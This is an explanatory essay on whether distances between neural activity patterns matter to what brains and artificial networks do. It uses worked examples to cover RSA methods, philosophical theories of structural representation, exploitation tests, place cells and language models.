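# Whether distances between neural representations matter for what a brain or network does

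## Distances between activity patterns, and four claims about them

The representational geometry of a brain area, or of a layer in an artificial neural network, is the set of distances and angles among the activity patterns that different inputs produce there. An activity pattern is a list of numbers. In a brain area, each number is the activity of one neuron, such as how often it fires just after a picture appears. In an artificial network, which is a program made up of many simple units that pass numbers to one another, each number is the output of one unit. Neuroscientists, and more recently people who study artificial networks, describe these systems by the distances between the patterns for different inputs. Many of them also take a short distance to mean that the system treats two inputs as similar in content or uses them in similar ways.

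Whether that further step is justified depends a good deal on the claim being made. "The geometry is meaningful" can be a modest claim about a correlation or a strong one about how a brain works, and researchers cite the same table of distances to support either.

### Patterns as points

Suppose an experimenter records from two neurons and counts their spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. A picture of a cat produces four spikes in the first neuron and one in the second, which gives the activity pattern (4, 1). A dog produces (3, 2) and a truck (0, 5). With one axis for each neuron, each picture becomes a point on a graph. A real recording may have hundreds of neurons and so hundreds of axes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, has one axis per voxel, a small block of tissue that contains many neurons. Nobody can draw a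 space with that many axes, but the arithmetic is the same. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) make the strong claim in *Representational geometry* that the geometry of these points "defines the nature of the representation".

There are several ways to measure the distance between two points. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each axis. For the cat and the dog, that is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. Cosine distance treats each pattern as an arrow from the origin and equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it does not depend on their lengths. Correlation distance equals 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns. This is the same as the cosine distance after subtracting each pattern's own average, so it does not depend on the overall level of activity either.

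| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1.41 | 0.06 | 0 |
| dog and truck | 4.24 | 0.45 | 2 |
| cat and truck | 5.66 | 0.76 | 2 |

The last column looks odd because two neurons are too few for a correlation. Activity can only rise or fall from the first neuron to the second, so the distance is 0 if both patterns change in the same direction and 2 if they change in opposite directions. More generally, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) note in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that correlation distance can be zero for patterns that differ. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) have a correlation distance of zero, but a later neuron that simply added up its inputs would receive 6 from one and 36 from the other. So choosing a distance measure involves an assumption about which differences matter to later processing.

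The reader is whatever receives the activity next, which can be a later brain area, a later layer, or the stage that produces the output. A very simple reader computes a weighted sum of the activities. For example, subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives 3 for the cat, 1 for the dog and −5 for the truck, so a cut-off at −2 separates the animals from the truck. A downstream neuron that does this is a reader. If an experimenter instead fits the weights to the recordings, the result is called a decoder, and the brain may contain nothing like it.

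Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish two ways to use a decoder. The first is as a statistical tool for measuring how much information a pattern carries, in which case the decoder can be complicated as long as it doesn't overfit. The second is as a model of how the brain itself reads the pattern. People who use decoders this way usually restrict themselves to weighted sums, because a single neuron could compute one. This restriction makes the model more plausible, but it doesn't show that any neuron computes that particular sum.

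### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares systems using the distances between their activity patterns. Kriegeskorte and Kievit break it into three steps. First, the experimenter picks a brain region and estimates an activity pattern for each stimulus, typically by averaging over many presentations. Second, the experimenter computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli and enters it in a table with the stimuli along both sides. This table is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It has zeros down the diagonal and the same numbers above and below it, so three distances fully specify the RDM for the cat, the dog and the truck, namely 1.41, 4.24 and 5.66. Third, the experimenter compares this RDM with another one.

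The other RDM can come from many sources. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) lists judgments of dissimilarity, how often people confuse two objects, reaction times, the inner layers of a network model, and hypotheses about which stimuli should lie close together. For example, people might rate how different the three things are on a scale from 0 to 10, giving 2 to cat and dog, 8 to dog and truck, and 9 to cat and truck. Ranking the numbers in each table gives 1, 2, 3 for both, so the rank correlation (Spearman's) is 1. If the raters had swapped the 8 and the 9, the correlation would have been 0.5.

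Nili and colleagues argue for comparing the ranks of the distances rather than their values, because a measurement such as fMRI may distort the underlying distances nonlinearly, so a model can reasonably predict little more than their order. Some hypotheses also predict ties. For example, if an area only separates animals from vehicles, the truck should be equally distant from the cat and the dog. For such hypotheses they recommend Kendall's tau-a, because the other rank correlations tend to overrate models that predict ties.

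The perfect score in the example is weak evidence. A common test shuffles the names of the stimuli in one table and checks how often the match is at least as good. Three names can be arranged in six ways, and one of these gives a perfect match, so a perfect score occurs by chance one time in six. Experiments therefore use many more stimuli. For example, the fMRI data that Nili and colleagues analyse cover 92 pictures, which form 4,186 pairs.

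The idea behind RSA is older than its use on brains. Around 1970 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that the relations among mental representations resemble the relations among the things they represent, which he called a second-order isomorphism. Whatever stands for a square in a person's head should be closer to whatever stands for a rectangle than to whatever stands for a smell, but it doesn't have to be square itself. According to *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, Shepard meant this correspondence to explain why an agent succeeds at a task. A correlation between two tables of distances is not enough to explain that.

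Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, turned the comparison of relations into a general method for neuroscience. *The topology of representational geometry* reports that over 3,300 works have cited their paper. They wanted to compare brains with network models without having to decide which model unit corresponds to which neuron or voxel, because there is often no good way to decide. The same problem arises between two people, and more so between a person and a monkey. Comparing tables of distances avoids it. If another animal contributes five neurons where the first contributed two, we can't tell which of the five corresponds to the first animal's first neuron. But three pictures still give three distances, and we can compare each one with the distance between the same two pictures in the first animal.

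*Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses an analogy with cities. The layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo can be compared even though São Paulo covers far more land. Similarly, a correlation between RDMs doesn't depend on their overall scale. But an RDM doesn't show which neuron did what, and very different sets of neurons can produce the same distances. For example, rotating the whole arrangement of activity patterns leaves every distance unchanged.

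### What "meaningful" can mean

A researcher who calls a geometry meaningful may be making any of four claims. The first is that the distances correspond to relations among stimuli, tasks or responses. The second is that certain information could be extracted from the patterns. The third, causal sensitivity, is that changing the distances would change later processing. The fourth and most ambitious, success relevance, is that the system does its task well because its internal distances match relations in the task's domain.

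RSA measures correspondence directly, which is enough for some purposes, but activity that corresponds to one thing often corresponds to several. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a person looking at apples and deciding whether to eat them. If the red apples of a variety tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a brain area that responds only to colour will appear to respond to ripeness. RDMs have the same problem. An RDM for thirty ripe and thirty unripe apples of this variety would show the same two blocks whether the area tracked ripeness or redness. Pohl and colleagues suggest using a variety that can be green and ripe at once.

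The claim that a reader could extract the information depends on noise, because neurons do not respond identically each time. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, independent of the signal, and equally large for every neuron and every stimulus. Then, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen show, the Euclidean distance between two average patterns determines exactly how well the best decoder can tell the stimuli apart. With a standard deviation of one spike, that decoder would confuse a cat with a dog in about 24 percent of trials and a cat with a truck in about 0.2 percent. Real noise rarely meets these assumptions, but one can often transform the data so that it roughly does. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* makes the general point that a single decoding analysis establishes whether particular information is available to a weighted sum, while the full distance matrix captures what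 is available to any weighted sum.

Brain activity can contain extractable information without correspondence. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI experiment on colour by Brouwer and Heeger. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the responses to each colour clustered tightly enough for a decoder to identify the colours. However, the arrangement of the clusters did not match how similar the colours look to people, as it did in V4, a later visual area. Decoding colour alone could have succeeded in both areas without revealing this difference.

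Neither of these claims implies that anything happens downstream. When a decoder succeeds, researchers sometimes speak of an "explicit representation", and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out that this goes with a "tacit assumption" that later neurons use the information. Pohl and colleagues give a case where the assumption fails. Activity from the area that represents ripeness may spill over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision to eat. Silencing the neighbouring area would not change what the person does, even though recordings from it would carry information about ripeness and predict the person's behaviour. The recordings would predict the behaviour because both depend on the area that represents ripeness.

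### Using a pattern and using a distance

Causal sensitivity to distances also requires more than the use of patterns. The two are easy to confuse, so it helps to construct two readers that differ only in this respect.

Suppose a look-up reader has three detectors, each of which triggers a word only when the incoming pattern falls within half a spike of a stored point: "cat" at (4, 1), "dog" at (3, 2) and "truck" at (0, 5). This reader uses the patterns, because replacing the dog pattern with the truck pattern will make the person say "truck". But the answer to the dog picture doesn't depend on where the cat's pattern lies. If the cat's pattern moved from (4, 1) to (40, 10), and its detector moved with it, the person would still say "dog" when shown the dog.

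Now consider a generalising reader. A person strokes a cat and is scratched, and afterwards the person's reluctance to stroke a thing decreases with the distance of its pattern from the cat's, (4, 1). The person is fairly reluctant to stroke the dog, at a distance of 1.41, and only slightly reluctant to stroke the truck, at 5.66. The response to the dog therefore depends on where the cat's pattern lay. If the cat had produced (0, 4), the person would have become reluctant to stroke the truck instead.

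Disrupting one pattern at a time would change behaviour with either reader, so telling the readers apart requires testing whether the response to one stimulus depends on the position of another. Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that geometry matters to function because other regions can easily group items that lie close together and ignore their differences, which provides a basis for generalisation. This is true of the generalising reader, but an RDM of a brain area does not show whether the area feeds a reader of that kind.

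The same example shows how causal sensitivity differs from success relevance. With the cat at (4, 1), the person's caution about cats carries over to dogs, which helps because dogs may also object to being stroked. With the cat at (0, 4), the person becomes wary of stroking trucks and goes on stroking strange dogs. Behaviour still depends on the distances just as much, but the distances no longer match the relations that matter for the task. Of the four claims, success relevance is closest to what Shepard wanted, and philosophers have defended it as a condition on representing by resemblance.

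### How the claims relate to standard evidence for representation

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer for representations into four dimensions, and three of them have formulas. Write s for the feature of interest, n for other features and r for the neural response. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given". Then:

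- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes;
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the feature accounts for;
- invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), which is 1 when, with s held fixed, other features make no difference to the response.

The remaining dimension is functionality, which means that later processes use the response as a source of information about the feature. It has no formula of this kind because, as they put it, "Use implies causality", and mutual information doesn't establish causation.

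These quantities can be calculated for the three pictures, each shown equally often and without noise, with s as the difference between animal and vehicle. Sensitivity is 1, since the pattern always identifies the category. Specificity is 0.92 bits divided by 1.58 bits, or 0.58, because the response also varies between cat and dog. Invariance to species is 0. If the truck moves from (0, 5) to (4, 2), the geometry changes greatly, and the truck is now at a distance of 1 from each animal, closer than the animals are to each other. All three quantities stay the same because the patterns are still distinct. With noise, distances would matter, but only to the extent that the clouds of responses overlap. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen give a similar example in which a stimulus moves but the overlaps, and therefore the encoded information, stay the same.

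So sensitivity fits the claim that a reader could extract the information, and none of the three formulas captures a correspondence between distances. Pohl and colleagues do relate RDMs to their scheme. Large distances between categories indicate sensitivity to the category, and small distances within a category indicate invariance to differences among its members. RDMs show specificity poorly, because averaging over presentations removes the variation that the stimulus does not explain. Pohl and colleagues add that comparing RDMs across brains, species and networks, which they consider perhaps the most powerful use of RSA, is not primarily about whether a feature is represented at all.

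They also allow that a match between a neural RDM and a behavioural one can be evidence of functionality. It is rather weak evidence by their own causal standard. Their apple example includes an area that only monitors what the person has just done, and its distances could match the behavioural RDM very closely without contributing to the behaviour.

Direct intervention provides stronger evidence. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Salzman and co-workers electrically stimulated neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area, a region that responds to visual motion. When they stimulated neurons that fire most for a certain direction, the monkey's reports shifted towards that direction. This is good evidence that later processing uses the activity of those neurons as a sign of motion. It doesn't show whether anything in the monkey's brain depends on the distance between the patterns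 for upward and leftward motion. To find that out, an experimenter would have to change the distance and see whether that changes how the monkey treats the two directions.

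## Correlation, structural correspondence and use

Philosophers disagree about whether the relations among a system's internal states help determine what those states represent. On one family of theories, a pattern represents motion because it reliably accompanies motion, and its distance from other patterns is irrelevant. On another, what a pattern represents depends partly on how the patterns are arranged. Most defenders of the second view now add that the system has to use the arrangement. Evidence of use is much harder to find than evidence that the arrangement matches the structure of what is represented.

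### What correlation leaves out

On the correlational account, a state represents what it reliably correlates with. If an activity pattern occurs when a dog is in view and rarely otherwise, it represents dogs.

The standard objection is that correlation cannot account for mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse that triggers a person's dog pattern in poor light. The person seems to have mistaken a horse for a dog. But the pattern covaries even better with the wider category "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it represents that category, the person has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The pattern also covaries with the light reflected from the dog and with the image on the retina, and correlation gives no reason to say that it represents the dog rather than either of these.

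Many philosophers therefore add a condition about function. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it gets this function from a history of successful use. The dog pattern represents dogs if evolution or learning preserved it because it helped people deal with dogs. If a horse then triggers the pattern, the pattern misrepresents the horse as a dog.

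Neither version gives distances a role. In the earlier example, the cat is at (4, 1), the dog at (3, 2) and the truck at (0, 5). If the dog's and truck's patterns had been swapped from the start, each pattern would covary with its object just as well and could have the same history of success. The dog's pattern would be 5.66 from the cat's and the truck's only 1.41, but on the correlational account each pattern would still represent its own object.

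A defender of this account can accept that distances have effects, as they do with the generalising reader, but denies that these effects bear on what the patterns represent. So distances could matter a great deal to what a brain does without helping to determine the content of its states.

### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

Paul Churchland defended the opposite view, which he called state-space semantics. He held that the content of a state depends on its position in the space of possible activity patterns, and that two people have similar concepts if their states occupy similar positions. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within a shared space, and that two brains have no obviously matching axes. Churchland could reply that two axes match if, for example, both track brightness. But then covariation with brightness fixes the content, as the correlational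 account holds.

Churchland replied in 1998 that two brains can share the shape that their patterns form even if their axes don't match. Laakso and Cottrell (2000), in *Content and Cluster Analysis*, measured this similarity in small networks trained to sort colours into categories. They gave different networks different numerical codes for the same colours and different numbers of internal units. They then compared the networks using essentially the method that Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini named RSA eight years later, and found similar geometries.

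This answers the complaint that the axes are not comparable, but it does less for the worry about content. If the smells of lemon, orange and petrol produced patterns at distances of 1.41, 4.24 and 5.66 in some system, their geometry would be identical to the one for the cat, the dog and the truck, but nobody would conclude that the system represents animals. We know that Laakso and Cottrell's patterns concern colours because the experimenters knew which colour they had fed in each time. The labels of any RDM likewise come from a record of which stimulus produced which pattern. Comparing geometries therefore relies on covariation to identify what each point represents. The distances might add information about how the system represents those things as related.

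Landau and Keren raise a similar problem for the recent claim that large AI models converge on one geometry because they all approximate the same reality. Matching distances may show that the models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what any internal state represents or what would count as that state being wrong.

### Structural correspondence, and why it is cheap

A more careful successor to Churchland's view appeals to structural correspondence, a mapping that preserves relations. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Let V be a relation among internal states v₁, v₂ and so on, and let H be a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence if some function f assigns a thing to each state such that, for every pair of states,

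V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

O'Brien and Opie (2004) use a slightly weaker definition, which requires relations among the states to be matched by relations among the things they represent, but not the reverse.

For distances, the natural relation is among three items. Let V(x, y, z) mean that pattern x lies closer to y than to z, and let H(a, b, c) mean that object a is more like b than like c. For the cat, the dog and the truck, the correspondence holds throughout because the distances come in the same order as the raters' judgments, even though distance between patterns and likeness between objects are different relations.

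But such correspondences are very easy to find. Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* illustrates this with a thermometer whose column stands at 12 cm for 0 °C, 44 cm for 1 °C and 5 cm for 2 °C. The heights go up and then down, so they don't preserve the order of the temperatures. We can still define one relation that holds between 0 °C and 1 °C and between 1 °C and 2 °C, and another that holds between 12 cm and 44 cm and between 44 cm and 5 cm. The mapping from temperature to height then matches the first relation to the second. We can define relations in this way for any two collections of the same size.

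Allowing only natural relations such as distance, and excluding invented ones, helps but isn't enough. The distances among the patterns for the cat, the dog and the truck come in the same order as the distances among London, Paris and Rome. If correspondence were sufficient for representation, these patterns would represent the three capitals, along with any other three things whose unequal distances come in that order. Accidental matches are much rarer with 92 stimuli than with three, but a match can also arise for reasons unrelated to how the system works. Nearly all defenders of the structural account therefore treat correspondence as only one part of representation.

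### Exploitation

The usual further requirement is exploitation, which means that the system uses the correspondence and that this use helps explain why it succeeds at some task. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on Shea to divide this requirement into causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Shea illustrates causal sensitivity with the colour of neurons. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in hue, and that under some mapping these differences mirror relations among objects around the person. The hues still don't represent those relations, because no process in the brain responds to differences in colour between neurons. Dyeing the neurons wouldn't change what the person does. Distances between activity patterns are a more promising candidate, since later neurons do receive the activity. But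 a reader that just looks up a response for each pattern also receives the activity, and it ignores the distances.

To illustrate success relevance, Williams imagines a frog whose brain does respond to distances between its activity patterns. By chance, these distances correspond to the distances among some asteroids in a faraway galaxy. The frog's brain is causally sensitive to the distances and the correspondence exists, but it contributes nothing to the frog's success, since a closer match with the asteroids wouldn't help the frog catch flies.

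This condition needs a standard of success that doesn't depend only on what an observer finds interesting. Shea bases this standard on whatever stabilised the behaviour, which may be natural selection, a contribution to the system's own persistence, or learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black flying things, and this disposition survives because those things have usually been food. So the frog succeeds when it catches food, but not when it catches a flying speck of dirt.

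Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) and Shea (2018) suggest ways of testing for exploitation that Artiga combines into one test. The experimenter strengthens the correspondence between the internal relation and the external one to see whether the system does its task better, and weakens it to see whether the system does worse. The test is informative only if the experimenter changes the relation while leaving everything else in place, including what each state covaries with.

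The test excludes some apparent cases. Artiga describes a cell in a cricket's ear that fires in response to the ultrasound of a hunting bat. Suppose the cell's firing rate is 50 times higher when on than when off, and an injection raises the ratio to 100. If the cell still turns on when there is a bat, and later neurons still treat it as "on", the cricket escapes just as often. It uses the two states but not the relation between them. A light-sensitive cell with many firing rates can work in the same way. As with the look-up reader, we could list each rate with its light intensity and its effect downstream, and the list would explain the cell's contribution without mentioning any relation between rates.

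An RSA correlation cannot pass or fail this test, because RSA leaves the correspondence as it is.

### Place cells, and a better case for distance

The standard positive example comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a certain part of its surroundings. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, so the pattern of co-activation corresponds to the layout of the places. The physical arrangement of the cells does not generally match this layout, because cells that are next to each other in the hippocampus need not stand for neighbouring places.

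A rat could exploit this to choose a route. Suppose it is at A and there is food at F. One route goes through B and C, and a shorter one goes through D. Before the rat sets off, its place cells fire in both sequences, A–B–C–F and A–D–F. A later stage selects the sequence with fewer steps, and the rat goes through D. That stage is causally sensitive to relations among the cells, because different links would have produced different sequences. Whether the rat reaches the food also depends on the links. If an experimenter strengthened the link between the cells for A and F, although a wall separates those places, the shortest sequence would lead the rat into the wall.

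Place cells sometimes fire before a run in the order in which they will fire during it, which researchers call preplay. But Artiga, following Shea, only supposes that rats use preplay to select the shortest route, and the route-planning mechanisms that Williams cites come from models. So the philosophers' favourite example rests on the assumption that the rat uses the correspondence.

The planner in the example also uses a different relation from the one in an RDM. It follows links between cells and counts steps, without ever comparing the whole activity patterns for two places. Nearby places activate overlapping groups of cells, so their patterns will also be close together, and an RDM would probably match the floor plan rather well. But if the planner works as described, these distances are a by-product of the links. Accepting that place cells are a structural representation therefore doesn't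 settle whether distances between activity patterns matter.

Template matching, another of Artiga's examples, comes closer to a case where an animal uses the distance between internal states. Many animals, including insects, rodents and fish, store something like a snapshot of the view from a place where they found food. Later they compare their current view with the snapshot and move in the direction that reduces the difference. The difference between the two internal states stands for the distance to the food. If it stopped growing with distance from the food, the animal would search in the wrong places. The animal therefore has to compute how far its present state is from the stored one. Researchers widely accept that animals do this, but they still disagree about how bees compute the difference. In one model, bees subtract the average direction of the landmarks in the current view from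 their average direction in the snapshot. In another, they compare patterns of light in small windows.

### Are structural representations a distinct kind?

Many defenders of structural representation want a kind of representation that clearly differs from a mere detector, such as a thermostat, so that they can attribute representations to brains but not to thermostats. Nirshberg and Shapiro argued in 2020 that the difference is only one of degree. The heights of a thermometer's column map onto temperatures in a way that preserves relations, with greater heights corresponding to higher temperatures. Someone who relies on the thermometer does better when this mapping is accurate, so the thermometer looks like a very simple map.

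The best reply is the example of the cricket's cell, which shows that a mapping can preserve relations, and the animal can depend on every state in it, without the animal using the relations. Artiga distinguishes five definitions of structural representation and thinks that the critics are right about a loose one and wrong about stricter ones. Each definition below keeps the requirements of those above it.

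| What the definition requires | An example that meets it |
|---|---|
| The correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
| The system also uses the relations between states | Associative learning in bees |
| Some component responds to those relations | Grouping features by synchronous firing |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | Template matching |
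| The system can do this offline, without current input from the target | Cognitive maps in rats |

The second and third rows differ in whether the system responds to the relation between its internal states, which matters for distances. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar has a link between two internal states, and the link is useful because yellow flowers tend to contain nectar. If a child paints the garden flowers pink, nearby bees learn a link between pink and nectar that stops being useful when the paint wears off. So the bees' success depends on whether the internal relation matches an external one. But probably nothing in the bee responds to the strength of the link. In the synchrony hypothesis, by contrast, neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire together when one object has both properties, and a later neuron detects that they fire together.

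Artiga uses the five definitions to argue that structural representation is not a distinct kind. The looser definitions include detectors, or pairs of detectors with a link between them. The stricter ones exclude these, but then the added features seem to be what distinguishes structural representations from detectors. There is a very good case that a rat represents a place if it can plan a route through it while elsewhere. That case seems to rest on the rat's ability to think about absent things rather than on correspondence, which the cricket also has. The added features can also occur separately. A circadian clock can keep time for days without daylight, which is a kind of offline use, although it is otherwise a simple detector of time.

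Maley, by contrast, argues that structural representation is a robust kind because it is the same thing as analog representation, in which a physical magnitude rises or falls with the thing it represents. The column of mercury in a thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises, and a map does something similar in two dimensions. This requirement excludes the scrambled thermometer. It also resembles what a rank correlation between RDMs measures, namely whether larger distances in one table go with larger distances in the other. But Maley gets a robust kind by grouping thermometers and maps with neurons that fire faster for stronger stimuli, so he gives up the contrast with detectors that many structuralists wanted. He also sets aside the question of what makes something a representation.

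This dispute matters little to the question about distances. Artiga accepts that structural correspondences can help to explain successful behaviour and doubts only that they are what makes a state a representation. An animal that finds food by comparing its view with a snapshot relies on the distance between the two, whether or not philosophers can assign the case to a natural kind.

### Can anyone observe them in the brain?

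Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that neuroscientists have not found any structural representations in neural activity. He is responding to philosophers who hold that neuroscience explains behaviour through mechanisms made of concrete parts acting on one another, and that structural representations are among those parts. If so, structural representations ought to be observable. Facchin adopts four conditions for them from Gładziejewski: the internal structure resembles its target, the resemblance guides action, it can do so when the target is absent, and the system can detect its own errors. If nothing in the brain meets all four conditions, these philosophers must give up either mechanisms or representations.

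Some of Facchin's evidence concerns the physical layout of the cortex. Neighbouring neurons in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, and neighbouring patches of the touch cortex mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin argues that moving the neurons around while keeping their connections intact would not change behaviour. He cites an experiment in which Hartmann and co-workers connected infrared sensors to the touch cortex of rats, sometimes following the layout of the body and sometimes not. All the rats eventually did well at the task, but those with the orderly wiring learned faster, so it may have helped them to learn. The experiment also changed which neurons received which signals, so it does not test the effect of layout alone.

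Representational geometry does not depend on this layout, because the distance between two activity patterns depends on how active each neuron is, not on where the neurons sit. Facchin's other objection to neural maps is that single neurons respond to many things. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, so cells do not map neatly onto places. A defender of neural maps can reply that whole activity patterns may be distinct for each place even if no single cell's activity is.

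This leads to Facchin's argument about activity patterns and RSA. An RDM is a table made by an experimenter, and no object in the brain corresponds to it. The patterns it summarises are real, but the parts of a concrete structure have to exist at the same time, and one group of neurons cannot respond to a cat, a dog and a truck in three different ways at once. A defender might follow Shea and say that a structural representation is a collection of states that need not occur together. Facchin answers that such a collection is an abstraction, and abstractions cannot be parts of a mechanism.

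Template matching suggests a better reply. The animal holds the snapshot in memory while it sees the current view, so both are physically present when it compares them. The generalising reader is similar. After the scratch, the cat's pattern is no longer active, but it has changed the connections, and this change determines how much reluctance each later pattern produces. The whole geometry does not have to exist in the brain at one moment in either case. The mechanism needs only a concrete trace of one pattern and a process whose output depends on how far the present pattern is from it. Someone who claims that a geometry matters therefore has to find the trace and the process, since an RDM does not contain them.

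In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Milkowski (2025) offer another reply to such sceptics, proposing that several correspondences can hold over the same neural states at once and that a mechanism can compare them to detect inconsistencies. They interpret RSA as a way to detect such networks of correspondences, but they too accept that RSA alone cannot fully characterise the mechanism that uses them.

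### What RSA can contribute

Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, is more optimistic about the method than Facchin, but acknowledges its limits. Philosophers call the physical state that carries a content its vehicle. A voxel's value can't be a vehicle because it is only a measurement, which later brain areas don't receive. Roskies calls it a proxy vehicle because it indicates where the real one might be. She calls the structures that RSA finds provisional representations because they have many of the features of representations, but evidence for the other features is still missing.

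The most serious gap is that RSA shows structural information is present in a signal, but not whether it is used. Roskies says that RSA doesn't provide even a proxy for what later processes do with the information. There is also some doubt about what a short distance reflects. In Facchin's example, the patterns for a smiling face and a puppy might be similar because the person likes both and the same evaluative process is at work, even if the brain represents the two quite differently.

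Roskies responds by tying the distances closely to behaviour. She cites a study by Charest and co-workers in which people looked at familiar and unfamiliar objects. Differences between people's neural geometries predicted differences in how similar they judged the familiar objects to be. This is more persuasive than a match averaged over a group, since a general fact about the objects wouldn't explain why each person's geometry fits their own judgments. Still, a person's history with the objects could have separately shaped the measured activity and the judgments. Roskies acknowledges that the study doesn't demonstrate causation.

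She also points out that psychologists accept mental representations on evidence that is no more direct. Shepard and Metzler found that the time people took to decide whether two drawings showed the same object increased in proportion to the angle between them. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate a mental image, although nobody had observed the vehicle. The comparison is fair for vehicles, but it is less helpful for showing that a representation is used. A reaction time is part of the person's behaviour, so whatever produces it must be doing something, whereas an fMRI pattern might be doing nothing.

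### Language models and the rival explanation

Williams applies the structural account to large language models, networks trained to predict text. Many of them have received only text, so it is unclear how they could represent anything else. Bender and Koller compared them to an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It may answer a message about coconuts convincingly, but it has never encountered one. If representing coconuts requires direct correlation with them, the octopus seems not to represent them. Structural correspondence seems to avoid this problem, because a model's internal distances could mirror relations among things it has never encountered.

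Researchers have found such matches, for example between a model's patterns for colour words and the similarities between the colours. But Williams argues that the match may be a side effect. People tend to use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of text partly match the structure of colour. A model that exploited only a correspondence with text would then also correspond to colour, but its correspondence to colour would not explain its success.

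To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what counts as success for the model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people don't hear about it for a while and keep writing "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to state the capital correctly, but still a success if its task is to predict the next word. Following Shea, he uses the model's training history to determine which task it has. Training on prediction alone rewards probable words, but further training on human ratings can reward answers for being true, which gives the model a task that concerns the world.

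A model that only predicts text might still exploit a correspondence with the world to make good predictions. Williams therefore proposes changing the model's internal geometry to bring it closer either to the real structure, such as which city is the capital of which country, or to the statistics of text, in which Australia may occur more often with Sydney than with Canberra. The change that improves performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits. In the closest existing experiment he discusses, Chen and co-workers pushed a model's patterns for cities away from the positions that matched their real coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the right countries. But they did not make the comparison with text statistics, and they scored answers for truth although the models had learned only to predict text.

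Even a successful experiment of this kind might leave the question of distance open. Williams finds some evidence of causal sensitivity in work where adding a fixed vector to a country's pattern made a model more likely to name the capital. He then asks whether processing is also sensitive to distance in activation space more broadly, and says this needs more empirical work. These are different kinds of sensitivity, because a component that adds the same vector to every country's pattern depends on the direction and length of the step from a country to its capital. It doesn't need to compare the distance from Poland to Warsaw with the distance from Poland to anything else, and it could work in a network that gave no special treatment to nearby patterns.

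## What a distance means for the circuit that reads the code

For simple circuits, we can work out exactly when the distance between two activity patterns has an effect. The answer depends on whether the circuit is still learning. A circuit with fixed connections responds to differences in some directions but not in others, however large those differences are. A circuit that is still learning generalizes from one pattern to others, and how much it generalizes depends on where the patterns lie.

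### A reader with fixed weights

Suppose a reader computes one or more weighted sums of an activity pattern h. We can write the weights as a matrix W, with one row for each sum, so that the output is Wh. The outputs for two patterns then differ by

Wh₁ − Wh₂ = W(h₁ − h₂).

The length of this difference, ‖W(h₁ − h₂)‖, is the functional distance between the two patterns for the circuit that reads them. An RDM usually contains ‖h₁ − h₂‖ instead, without W.

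The distance between two patterns and the difference in a reader's output can disagree completely. Take the patterns h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (1, 5) and h₃ = (2, 0), and a reader with weights (1, 0), whose output is the activity of the first neuron. The last column adds a second reader, with weights (0, 1).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Functional distance, reader (1, 0) | Functional distance, reader (0, 1) |
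|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ and h₃ | 5.10 | 1 | 5 |

h₂ is five times as far from h₁ as h₃ is, yet the reader (1, 0) gives the same output for h₁ and h₂. Someone looking at the RDM would group h₁ with h₃, and for this reader that is the wrong grouping. For the other reader it is the right one. Since a brain area usually sends its activity to several others, both readers could exist at once, and there would be no single answer to how different the patterns are for the rest of the brain.

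The patterns for the cat, the dog and the truck, (4, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 5), lie on a straight line because each contains five spikes. A reader that subtracts the second neuron's activity from the first's gives functional distances of 2 between cat and dog, 6 between dog and truck, and 8 between cat and truck, which are 1.41 times the Euclidean distances. A reader that adds the two neurons' activity gives 5 for all three patterns, so its functional distances are all zero.

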